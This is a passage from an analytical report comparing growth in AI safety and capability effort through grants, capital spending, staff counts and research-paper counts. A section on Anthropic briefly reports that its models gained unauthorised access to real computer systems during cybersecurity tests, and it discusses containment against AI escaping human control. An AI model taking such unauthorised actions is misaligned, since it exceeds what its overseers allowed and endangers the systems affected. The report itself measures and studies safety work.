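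### Public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced AI models and researches safeguards, receives £66 million a year. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is $86 million, more than any funder in Manifund's table gave in 2025 except Coefficient Giving. Adding $86 million to the table's totals for both years reduces the growth between them from 227 percent to 197 percent.

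*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that the government would give the institute an additional £120 million, without saying over how many years. The institute's annual budget would nearly triple if all the money came in one year, or rise by about 60 percent if it were spread evenly over three. The same government budget contains £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

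Governments pay for capability effort too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million. The October budget added £140 million for the unit to back British AI companies. Some of those companies may do safety work, but the money is meant to help them grow.

Public and private totals overlap as well. The institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. In the United States, $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned for safety research over 2023 and 2024 came from Open Philanthropy.

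### What companies spend on safety

The largest gap in the grant totals is probably spending on safety teams inside AI companies. The Centre for Effective Altruism could include companies in 2017 because DeepMind had only three or four full-time safety researchers. A rough calculation for 2023 put the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, at about $32 million a year. It multiplied guesses about team sizes by typical salaries and doubled the result to cover offices, computers and other costs.

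The multiplier of two came from nonprofits. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. A company with its own supply of chips can give each researcher far more compute than these nonprofits can, so the multiplier may be much too small.

OpenAI's compute bill gives a sense of how much could be missing. It was $16 billion in 2025, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If OpenAI used 3.5 percent of that compute, worth $560 million, for safety research, it spent as much on safety as all the funders in the 2025 table combined, even without counting its researchers' salaries. Finding out how companies divide their compute between research and customers, and between kinds of research, requires other evidence.

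Companies also give compute away. In October 2026, Nvidia promised to provide compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table. The $250 million is presumably the price Nvidia would charge, which may be well above its cost of making the chips.

### Capital spending on the capability side

The most common measure of capability effort is capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported a Financial Times count of the four companies' spending. They spent $410 billion in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77 percent. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy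 said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, 2026), and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (*Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, SiliconANGLE, 2026).

This greatly overstates capability effort. Some of the money has nothing to do with AI, such as what Amazon spends on warehouses. Much of the rest buys chips that aren't used to develop better models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that around half of Meta's compute went to choosing posts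 and advertisements for its users. The five developers also use much of their own share to answer customers' questions.

Capital spending also counts the full cost of a chip in the year a company buys it, although the chip will work for several years. When purchases grow by 77 percent a year, each year's spending is much larger than the value of the equipment the company used up that year. But capital spending leaves out the salaries of capability researchers, which are very high at the leading companies.

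OpenAI's compute bill is closer to what a race model needs because it covers only one developer, though it still includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the bill would rise to $50 billion in 2026, an increase of about 213 percent. Anthropic's bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in 2025. Adding these bills to the capital spending of the big technology companies would count some spending twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from cloud providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

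Whether safety or capability spending is growing faster depends on the measure. Between 2025 and 2026, grants from the eight established funders grow by 154 percent, twice the growth rate of capital spending but well below that of OpenAI's compute bill. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.93 for grants, 0.57 for capital spending and 1.14 for OpenAI's compute bill.

Comparing spending alone overstates the growth of safety effort relative to capability effort, because it ignores changes in prices. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips provide about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, so a developer that triples its spending on chips in a year gets nearly four times as much computing power. Safety grants that pay for compute also benefit, but safety organisations spend heavily on staff too, and staff are getting more expensive.

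### Where 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 come from

People who argue that the world neglects AI safety often quote a ratio of capability spending to safety spending, such as 100 to 1 or 10,000 to 1. The figures above can produce ratios that differ by even more than this factor of a hundred.

| Capability spending | Safety spending | 2025 | 2026, planned or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | Coefficient Giving's own AI figures | 1,170 to 1 | 725 to 1 |
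| Capital spending of the four companies | All funders in the bulletin | 720 to 1 | 390 to 1 |
| OpenAI's compute bill | All funders in the bulletin | 28 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

The trend also depends on the measure. Grants nearly double in a year relative to capital spending, but hardly grow relative to OpenAI's compute. Every ratio in the table would be lower if it included company safety budgets. The ratios don't show how much safety spending would be worthwhile, which Jones has estimated separately.

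A ratio of roughly 100 to 1 is easy to defend for 2025. It assumes that $57 billion, or 14 percent of the four companies' capital spending, went into making AI more capable, compared with $566 million in grants. It also leaves out company safety teams.

With the same capital spending, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 requires a safety total of $41 million. 80,000 Hours estimated almost exactly that amount for 2019, so dividing the capital spending of 2025 by the grants of 2019 gives about 10,000 to 1. To get the same ratio with both figures from 2025, someone would have to exclude 93 percent of the grants in the bulletin, for instance by counting only a few kinds of technical research as safety while still counting every data centre as capability.

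## Counting people, from 2022 to 2026

A headcount, unlike a spending total, doesn't rise when a safety researcher moves to a better-paid job. But safety researchers are hard to find because they work at companies, universities, charities and government offices under many job titles. Anyone counting them has to rely on public sources such as team pages.

Stephen McAleese counted the people working on AI safety in 2022 and again in 2025. He published both counts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many safety researchers write, and readers there questioned the numbers row by row.

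### Two lists of organisations

McAleese lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many full-time equivalents each one devotes to it, and adds them up. His 2022 estimate uses the narrow count, which covers work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI. His most reliable evidence was web pages that list an organisation's researchers, followed by answers from people who worked there, the names of authors on safety publications, and LinkedIn.

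The 2022 tables came to 277 technical researchers and 86 others, which he rounded to 300 and 100. Technical research means machine learning and conceptual work on making AI systems safe. The others worked on policy, governance and questions about the field itself. Each organisation had a range as well as a best guess, and some of the ranges were wide: DeepMind had 20 technical researchers, but the true number could have been anywhere from 5 to 60. The low ends for technical research add up to 99 and the high ends to 558. (The real margin of error is narrower, since the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.)

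*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) repeats the exercise with a longer list. McAleese found organisations with the help of Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web, and then visited their websites himself. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and he calls each final number an intuitive guess. The list has 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and about 500 people in other roles. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40.

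The estimate for a single organization can be quite uncertain. The first version listed Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether the larger number included hackathon volunteers. McAleese said it was a mistake, and the corrected list has one row with 30.

### Growth of 4 percent or 56 percent from the same lists

McAleese reports that technical staff grew by 21 percent a year. He fitted an exponential curve to totals for 2010 to 2025, but he didn't have a separate count for each year and assumed that every organisation had been its present size since the year it began. His totals therefore include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, although the Centre for Effective Altruism found only three or four working there full-time in 2017.

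That assumption makes the early totals too high and the curve too flat. It also treats existing organisations as having a constant size, so the total can rise only when a new organisation appears. In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, and the fitted growth rate was 28 percent a year.

He published the founding year and size of every organisation, so it is easy to check how much this matters. The table shows growth in technical staff between 2022 and 2025, calculated in several ways. All the figures except the rounded totals come from adding up his rows.

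| Calculation | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only organisations with their own row in 2022 | 197 | 223 | 4% |
| 2025 list, every organisation at its present size from the start | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| McAleese's rounded totals | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Organisations with their own row in 2022, plus any that began later | 197 | 461 | 33% |
| 2025 list, every organisation growing steadily from one person | 158 | 604 | 56% |

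The 4 percent is the growth of a fixed group of 21 organisations, several of which closed or disappeared from the list. Apart Research and Anthropic together added 51 people, while the other 19 organisations shrank from 178 people to 153. So nearly all the growth in McAleese's totals comes from organisations that were not listed separately in 2022.

Some of those organisations were new, such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the AI Security Institute. But 143 of the 604 people counted in 2025 worked at organisations that, by McAleese's dates, already existed in 2022 but were missing from the 2022 technical table. One is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which was founded in 2018 and had 20 people. Counting these organisations in 2025 but not in 2022 exaggerates growth.

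The 2022 total has an oddity with the opposite effect. It includes 80 people under "Other", mostly independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. The 2025 list has no such row, though it lists a few individuals and programmes separately. The calculation that yields 33 percent leaves out both the 80 and the 143. It still doesn't compare like with like, because the 2025 search was more thorough and probably found small new organisations of a kind that the 2022 search would have missed.

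A modeller who needs a single growth rate for technical staff could reasonably use about 30 percent a year. The 16 and 56 percent figures both depend on an invented history for each organisation, and McAleese's own 2022 count falls between the totals those histories give for that year. The unrounded totals of 277 and 604 also give 30 percent.

Even 56 percent is well below the recent growth in grants, which rose by about 136 percent between 2024 and 2025. Grants often pay for several years of work, and some of the money goes to higher salaries and compute, so one would expect staff to grow more slowly than funding. But the gap is large enough that a race model's results will differ considerably depending on which series it uses.

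### Policy, governance and everyone else

For people outside technical research, the two totals are 100 and 500, which implies growth of 71 percent a year. McAleese gives about 30 percent. He says a straight line fits his yearly totals well. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage falls as the field gets bigger, and the 30 percent can only be an average over the period.

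His 2025 list again implies a much larger field in 2022 than he counted at the time. The listed organisations that existed by 2022 have 294 non-technical staff, about three times his earlier estimate of 100. If all of them had already reached their 2025 size in 2022, growth since then would be only 18 percent a year.

Part of the difference comes from what McAleese counted as AI safety. In the 2022 table, he counted 4 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, after readers persuaded him to lower his estimate from 10. In 2025 he counted 25. Someone who works there replied that the centre covers a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. That would be about 6 people. McAleese answered that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation worked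 on safety, and that some guesses may have been too high.

Some of the growth was real. The European AI Office, the policy side of the UK institute and its American counterpart account for 85 of the people on the 2025 list, and none of these bodies existed in 2022. McAleese also found that the number of people with the label "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, or nearly 90 percent a year. Researchers choose these labels themselves, though, and some may have been doing the same work before the label became popular.

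Counting technical and non-technical staff together gives 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of 40 percent a year. This is higher than the rate for technical staff alone because the non-technical count grew faster, and that count is less reliable. The combined rate is also a poor input for a model in which safety knowledge comes from technical research. A new policy adviser may make a catastrophe less likely, but probably by changing what companies do, which many race models represent in another way.

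### Who is missing

One commenter on McAleese's 2025 post, recalling the field in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. The post's estimate was about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the error to the assumption of constant size.

Another reader noticed that McAleese kept revising past figures upwards. In 2022 he had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and by 2025 he put it above 100. The reader suggested that with each new count McAleese was finding people who had already worked on safety for years, and that the 2025 total was therefore probably too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese attributed the revisions to adding organisations to his list and changing his assumption about how they grew. Only the added organisations support the reader's argument, because the new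 growth assumption would have raised the past figures even if the list had stayed the same.

If the reader is right, there were 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. That would matter a great deal for estimates of the field's size, but less for estimates of its growth, provided that both counts missed about the same fraction of people. Comparing a revised figure for 2022 with an unrevised one for 2025 would make growth look too slow.

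A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, which is different from counting people who work on AI safety. Many academics work on it, some of them full-time, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. He thought that Chinese groups in particular were missing. His own centre had 10 people on the list, and he estimated 18. (In 2022 McAleese had given it 25, so anyone who compares the two lists will see a centre that lost more than half of its safety researchers in three years.)

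Readers were also surprised that the list had only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and estimated their size partly from research agendas and publications. He accepted that his counts could be too low, because the companies were growing quickly and many of their staff might work on safety only some of the time.

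McAleese's count is supposed to be in FTEs, but it would probably miss an engineer who spends a fifth of the week on safety. If companies spread safety work across more teams as they grow, a count of dedicated teams will grow more slowly than the work does.

New entrants are hard to count for a similar reason. About 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety training fellowships in 2026, roughly twice McAleese's total for 2025. If most of them found jobs in the field, it would grow far faster than 40 percent. But some people do more than one fellowship, some don't stay, and organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise them all. Counting fellows as full researchers would treat a few months of training as a year's work.

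### Does twice the staff produce twice the research?

Race models require an estimate of how much knowledge a given number of staff produces. In Jones's equation, whether output grows as fast as staff depends on λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work.

McAleese addressed a version of this question in 2022 using Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unequally researchers publish. If C people publish one article in some period, then C/X^n people publish X articles, where n is usually about 2. McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. About 80 people had written one post in the previous six months, so the formula gives about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. He then doubled C and found that the total number of posts doubled.

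It had to double because C multiplies every term in the sum. The calculation assumes that newcomers will be as productive as the people already there, so it can't be used to test this. It also counts posts, so it can count the same idea twice if two people post it. McAleese himself notes that more posts won't necessarily mean faster progress, and that extra researchers help most when the group can split a large problem into parts. Headcount could grow 30 percent a year while safety knowledge grows much more slowly.

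### Ten times as many people at OpenAI

Most people measuring capability effort start from company staff totals. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article about when AI might match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, says that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, or roughly 80 percent a year. Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period, which means growth of at least 32 percent a year if the period was four years.

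A commenter on McAleese's post used these figures, along with a doubling of machine learning papers every two years, to suggest that the capability field was growing by "more like 30-40% per year". The commenter didn't show the calculation. The range is consistent with the lower limit for Anthropic and DeepMind and with the growth in papers, but it is far below the figure for OpenAI. The commenter compared this range with McAleese's fitted 21 percent for safety research and concluded that capability research was growing somewhat faster. If the safety growth rate is instead near 30 percent, the difference nearly disappears at the lower end of the range.

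OpenAI's growth was also very uneven. During 2023 its staff rose from 375 in February to 770, according to The Information, a technology news site, while Anthropic's rose from 85 to 300. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent a year at OpenAI, said it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in that time (Çelebi, 2025, *A former engineer reveals what it's really like inside OpenAI*). The company had roughly 4,000 people in January 2026, according to *OpenAI*, Palazzolo and Muppidi's chart of its leadership. By March it had about 4,500 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report described by Tetley (2026).

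| Period | OpenAI staff | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to February 2023 | 300 to 375 | 25% |
| February to late 2023 | 375 to 770 | 105% |
| Late 2023 to March 2025 | 770 to 3,000 | 290% |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | 3,000 to 4,500 | 50% |
| March to December 2026, planned | 4,500 to 8,000 | 78% |

Even the total is uncertain. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*, a page from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, gives 10,021 employees for June 2026, more than twice the press figure from three months earlier. Despite its title, the page presumably covers the whole company, because it lists OpenAI's founding year and thousands of staff in sales and engineering. It reports that staff grew by 76 percent in a year, while the press figures show growth of 50 percent for the year to March. The two kinds of source therefore differ less on growth than on size.

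### Most new staff are not researchers

Total staff is a poor stand-in for the number of capability researchers because it also includes safety researchers and people who work in sales, customer support, contracts and payroll. 80,000 Hours says it's hard to define the workforce that truly advances capabilities, as opposed to selling the product or doing other machine learning research. Estimates depend heavily on the definition. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the number of AI capability researchers above 100,000. McAleese replied that his own figure would be far lower because he would include only people who push forward the state of the art.

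Total staff grows at the same rate as the number of researchers only if researchers remain the same fraction of staff, and job advertisements suggest that this fraction is falling. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the positions open at the leading companies in early March 2026 by type. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Within a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both.

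A rough calculation shows how this could affect a growth rate. Suppose that 1,000 (an invented number) of OpenAI's 4,500 employees in March 2026 did capability research, and that the company hired 3,500 more people in the same proportions as its job advertisements. About 245 of the new hires would be researchers. Total staff would grow by 78 percent, but capability researchers by only about 25 percent.

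The true number could be well above 25 percent. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and that advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there. Companies may also recruit well-known researchers without advertising. Many people outside the research category also contribute to capability effort. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, for example, and Anthropic was hiring people to build the simulated environments in which it trains its models. An engineer in one of these jobs may add more to capability than a researcher whose project fails.

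The advertisements do at least indicate that the error is upward. As long as sales teams grow faster than research teams, growth in total staff overstates the growth of human capability effort. It also leaves out the research that AI systems do. OpenAI's 80 percent a year is therefore better read as an upper limit on the growth in its number of researchers than as an estimate of it. For the capability field as a whole, 30 to 40 percent is a guess based on very little, but the staffing data don't clearly contradict it.

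### The Bloomberg count of March 2026

McAleese's company rows were one outsider's guesses. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for figures, and they declined. She then had Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work.

Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so the effort share was at most 3.4 percent of all staff. Olson (2026) used the result in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* to argue that the companies' staffing doesn't match their talk about safety. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted the column, and the numbers here come from Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

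The definition of safety was broad, and included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. Glass.ai also looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. Bug bounty participants are often outsiders working in their spare time, so it's hard to see how they fit a count of full-time staff. The column doesn't say how many of the 373 were bug bounty participants, or how Glass.ai decided whether someone with a vague title worked on safety.

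OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that all its key teams worked partly on safety, and that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a higher number, but readers made the same objection to McAleese's company rows, and it may well be correct. Olson took the refusals as a sign that safety may matter less to the companies than they say.

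When a company hires a thousand salespeople, safety's share of all staff falls, even if nobody in research has changed jobs. The relevant share for a race model is safety staff as a fraction of the people who do either safety or capability research, which must have been higher than 3.4 percent. Calculating how much higher would require knowing how many of the 11,000 did research.

Comparing Olson's count with McAleese's doesn't give a reliable growth rate either. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in September 2025, and Olson's count, from Glass.ai, was 119 six months later, which would mean the number nearly tripled. Anthropic was growing quickly, but most of the difference probably comes from counting different kinds of work.

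### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

A few months later, Anthropic changed its own numbers by much more than ordinary hiring could. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), set out the company's response. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, beginning in April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described their new teams as security, reliability and privacy.

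Whether this increased safety effort depends on the definition:

| What counts as safety staff | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety teams at Anthropic (McAleese, 2025) | 40 | 40 | none |
| Broad safety staff at Anthropic (Glass.ai, 2026) | 119 | 269 | +126% |
| Broad safety staff at all four companies (Glass.ai, 2026) | 373 | 523 | +40% |

These figures assume that nothing else changed and that Glass.ai would have counted all 150. With the broad definition, a single company's decision raises the four-company total by as much as the whole field grew in an average year by McAleese's estimate. The effort share rises from 3.4 to 4.8 percent of all staff.

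The narrow count is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Privacy and reliability work is mostly about ordinary harms and keeping the product running, but some security work may belong in the count. Part of Anthropic's response was to harden the closed environments where it tests its models and to monitor what they do there. If the catastrophe in a race model is AI escaping human control, an engineer who builds better containment is doing the work that the narrow count is meant to measure. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 150 did that.

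The timing of a headcount also matters. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the engineers as seconded, which normally means a temporary move, and Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet exit criteria. A headcount in March would exclude all 150, one in August would include them, and one after they returned to product work would exclude them again. An FTE count for the year handles this better. If all 150 moved on 1 April and stayed through December, they would add about 113 FTEs in 2026, and fewer if some moved later or left earlier.

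Moving these engineers into safety work didn't necessarily slow capability research, because they had been building features for customers. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. But Anthropic also assigned security and safeguard work to some of its pretraining researchers, who run the first and largest stage of training a model. Each one who switched full-time added one person to safety effort, broadly defined, and removed one from capability effort. The reports don't give the number of pretraining researchers reassigned, though their reassignment matters most for a race model.

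## Counting research papers, from 2023 to 2026

A count of papers can include people whom a count of safety organisations misses, such as a university group that publishes one safety paper a year. It also measures safety and capability research in the same unit. But researchers published more than a million AI articles between 2017 and 2022, too many to read, so people who count safety papers rely on software to find them.

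### How software finds a safety paper

ETO, the Georgetown data project, produces the largest count. It starts from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints and working papers. It uses one model to identify the articles about AI and another to identify which of those are about safety.

ETO's *Documentation* for the database explains how ETO built the safety model. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one. They then used 83 simple rules to guess the labels of articles nobody had read. Most rules check for certain words in the title or abstract, or for certain publication dates. ETO combined these guesses, trained a statistical model on them, and ran the model on its English-language AI articles.

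In a test against hand-labelled articles, 73.1 percent of the articles the model picked out were about safety, and it found 79.8 percent of the safety articles. Two researchers who labelled the same 256 articles agreed on only 75 percent of them.

These error rates may not hold for the full database, because ETO took some of its hand-labelled articles from conferences and workshops where safety is a common topic. If they did hold, the wrong inclusions and omissions would nearly cancel, and 30,000 articles picked out by the model would correspond to about 27,500 real safety articles. But nearly all AI articles in the database are about other topics, and wrongly picking out just one in 100 of 1.2 million such articles would add 12,000 articles to the count by mistake.

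Errors that stay proportional to the number of papers don't affect the measured growth rate. The rules about publication dates are more worrying, because ETO chose them to help separate safety work from other work. If the model is more likely to label an article as safety because it is recent, some of the measured growth comes from the model rather than from an increase in safety research.

### Two percent of AI research

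ETO has published three editions of its safety count, each covering six years.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Growth from first to last year | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 315% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 312% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 160% in ten countries | 21% | 12% |

The top row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and the middle row from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The bottom row uses ETO's current country table, which lists 11,829 articles with American authors. That is 21 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The growth figure of 160 percent is an estimate that assumes steady growth in each of the ten leading countries and counts an article twice if its authors come from two of those countries.

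Both earlier reports put safety at about 2 percent of AI research worldwide. According to Semafor, which had early access to ETO's first results, safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent of Chinese ones.

ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that safety research grew by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, while all AI research grew by 121 percent. Safety's share must therefore have risen by almost 90 percent in five years. If both grew steadily, the share went from about 1.7 percent in 2017 to 3.2 percent in 2022. ETO explains the unchanged 2 percent by saying that AI research as a whole is growing too, but that figure is a rounded average over six years, so it doesn't show the rise.

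Safety articles grew by 33 percent a year and all AI articles by 17 percent, which correspond to logarithmic rates of 0.285 and 0.159. If all AI articles count as capability effort, the break-even ratio is 0.159 / 0.285, or about 0.56, so growth in safety effort would need to be only a little more than half as effective as growth in capability effort to break even. This ratio is much more hopeful than those from money or headcounts, but it depends heavily on whether published articles are a fair sample of capability effort.

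The share has probably risen a little since. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10 percent of all English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in total, so 56,000 safety articles would be a little under 3 percent.

### Why the American share fell from 40 percent to 21

Other countries catching up may explain part of this, but the number of American articles shows that it can't explain all of it. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India.

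Forty percent of 30,000 is 12,000 American articles for 2017 to 2022, and 30 percent of 45,000 is 13,500 for 2018 to 2023. The current table has 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, a period that drops 2018 and adds 2024. Since American output was growing, the total should have risen. It fell by about 1,700, so ETO must have changed its data for the earlier years.

The most likely cause is a new method that ETO adopted in 2025 for matching authors to organisations and countries. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO warned that some publication counts had gone down as a result. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial catalogue, and lost about 7 percent of its publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions, so it shouldn't have changed the American share much. ETO doesn't discuss American safety research in particular, so the link to the new matching method is an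 inference.

China's share also suggests that the data changed. China would probably have gained some of the 19 points that the American share lost if faster growth elsewhere had caused the drop, but its share is 12 percent in every edition. Among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, the American share fell from 58 to 30 percent and China's from 20 to 16 percent. Articles whose authors have no known country still count toward the total, so every country's share can fall at once if ETO assigns fewer articles to countries.

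Anyone who wants a growth rate should therefore take both years from the same edition. Comparing the American totals in the oldest and newest editions suggests a decline of about 1 percent, but the newest edition alone shows growth of 66 percent. For the same reason, the drop from 312 percent to about 160 percent in the table isn't good evidence that safety research slowed.

Late additions can also change the figures for the same years. ETO first counted 1.2 million articles across all AI research from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 121 percent. By December 2024, it counted 1.34 million articles for those years, with growth of 132 percent. Recent articles take time to reach the database, so the count for the latest year in any edition is usually too low.

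A modeller can avoid some of these problems by using safety labels to count every year's articles from a single edition. ETO's *Documentation* for a related dataset describes such labels, which ETO made with the same model for the articles in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A project published in 2026 covered far fewer papers but included more recent ones. It classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 percent.

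| Year | Accepted papers | Growth | Safety papers | Growth | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | | 9 | | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 36% | 26 | 189% | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 27% | 31 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 7% | 48 | 55% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 32% | 101 | 110% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 35% | 370 | 266% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 38% | 744 | 101% | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | | 999 | | 8.3% |

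Even before NeurIPS, the number of safety papers in 2026 was 111 times the number in 2019, and safety's share of accepted papers was 25 times as high. The conferences accepted between 20 and 30 percent of submissions throughout, so they didn't simply become easier to get into.

From 2019 to 2025, the last year with all three conferences, the number of safety papers grew by 109 percent a year and the number of all papers by 29 percent. A small error in the low 2019 count of safety papers would not change their annual growth rate much. If the classifier had missed three safety papers that year, so that the true number was 12 instead of 9, the increase by 2025 would be 62-fold instead of 83-fold, but annual growth would still be 99 percent.

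The project used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to classify each paper by its title and abstract. The four categories were AI safety (work on advanced AI and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and rated on a seven-point scale how central safety was to the paper.

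The validation was weaker than ETO's. The project's compilers revised the instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, and they published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper so readers could find mistakes. They didn't report an error rate against human labels. They admit that the border between safety and neighbouring categories is fuzzy.

Six subfields contain 89 percent of the safety papers:

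| Subfield | Papers | What it studies |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | What happens inside AI models |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to behave as intended |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resistance to inputs designed to cause errors |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Finding ways to make models misbehave |
| Safeguards | 199 | Protections against harmful use or output |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check |

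Alignment training can count as both safety and capability work, as OpenAI's instruction-following project did. Counting it only as capability work would remove a fifth of the safety papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities (55 papers), monitoring (53) and research on scheming and deception (34) hardly existed in the early years.

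Only nine papers were about controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, the subject Redwood Research studies with its large grant from Coefficient Giving. The conference count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much of the work in this subfield appears.

### Why the two counts disagree

ETO's safety articles grew by about 33 percent a year in its two earlier editions, less than a third of the rate at the conferences. Much of the difference comes from how each project defines safety. ETO includes explainability and unwanted bias, which many researchers were already studying in 2017. The conference project puts most of that work into other categories and limits safety to a narrower group of topics that barely existed in 2019. A field can double every year much more easily from nine papers than from thousands.

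ETO's list of companies with the most safety articles shows how broad its definition is. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts, is on the list with 93 articles from 2019 to 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten. In the conference data, where safety papers had to concern advanced AI or misalignment, OpenAI researchers appear on 74 papers and Anthropic researchers on 51.

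The two projects also compare safety research with different kinds of AI research. ETO's total includes many articles that apply AI to other subjects, such as medicine. The conferences mostly publish new methods, and their content can change quickly as researchers' interests change. In 2022, safety's share was about 1 percent at the conferences, compared with an estimated 3.2 percent in ETO's data. By 2024, the conference share had risen to 4.2 percent. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 91 percent appeared in 2024 or later, while ETO's latest data stop at the end of 2024.

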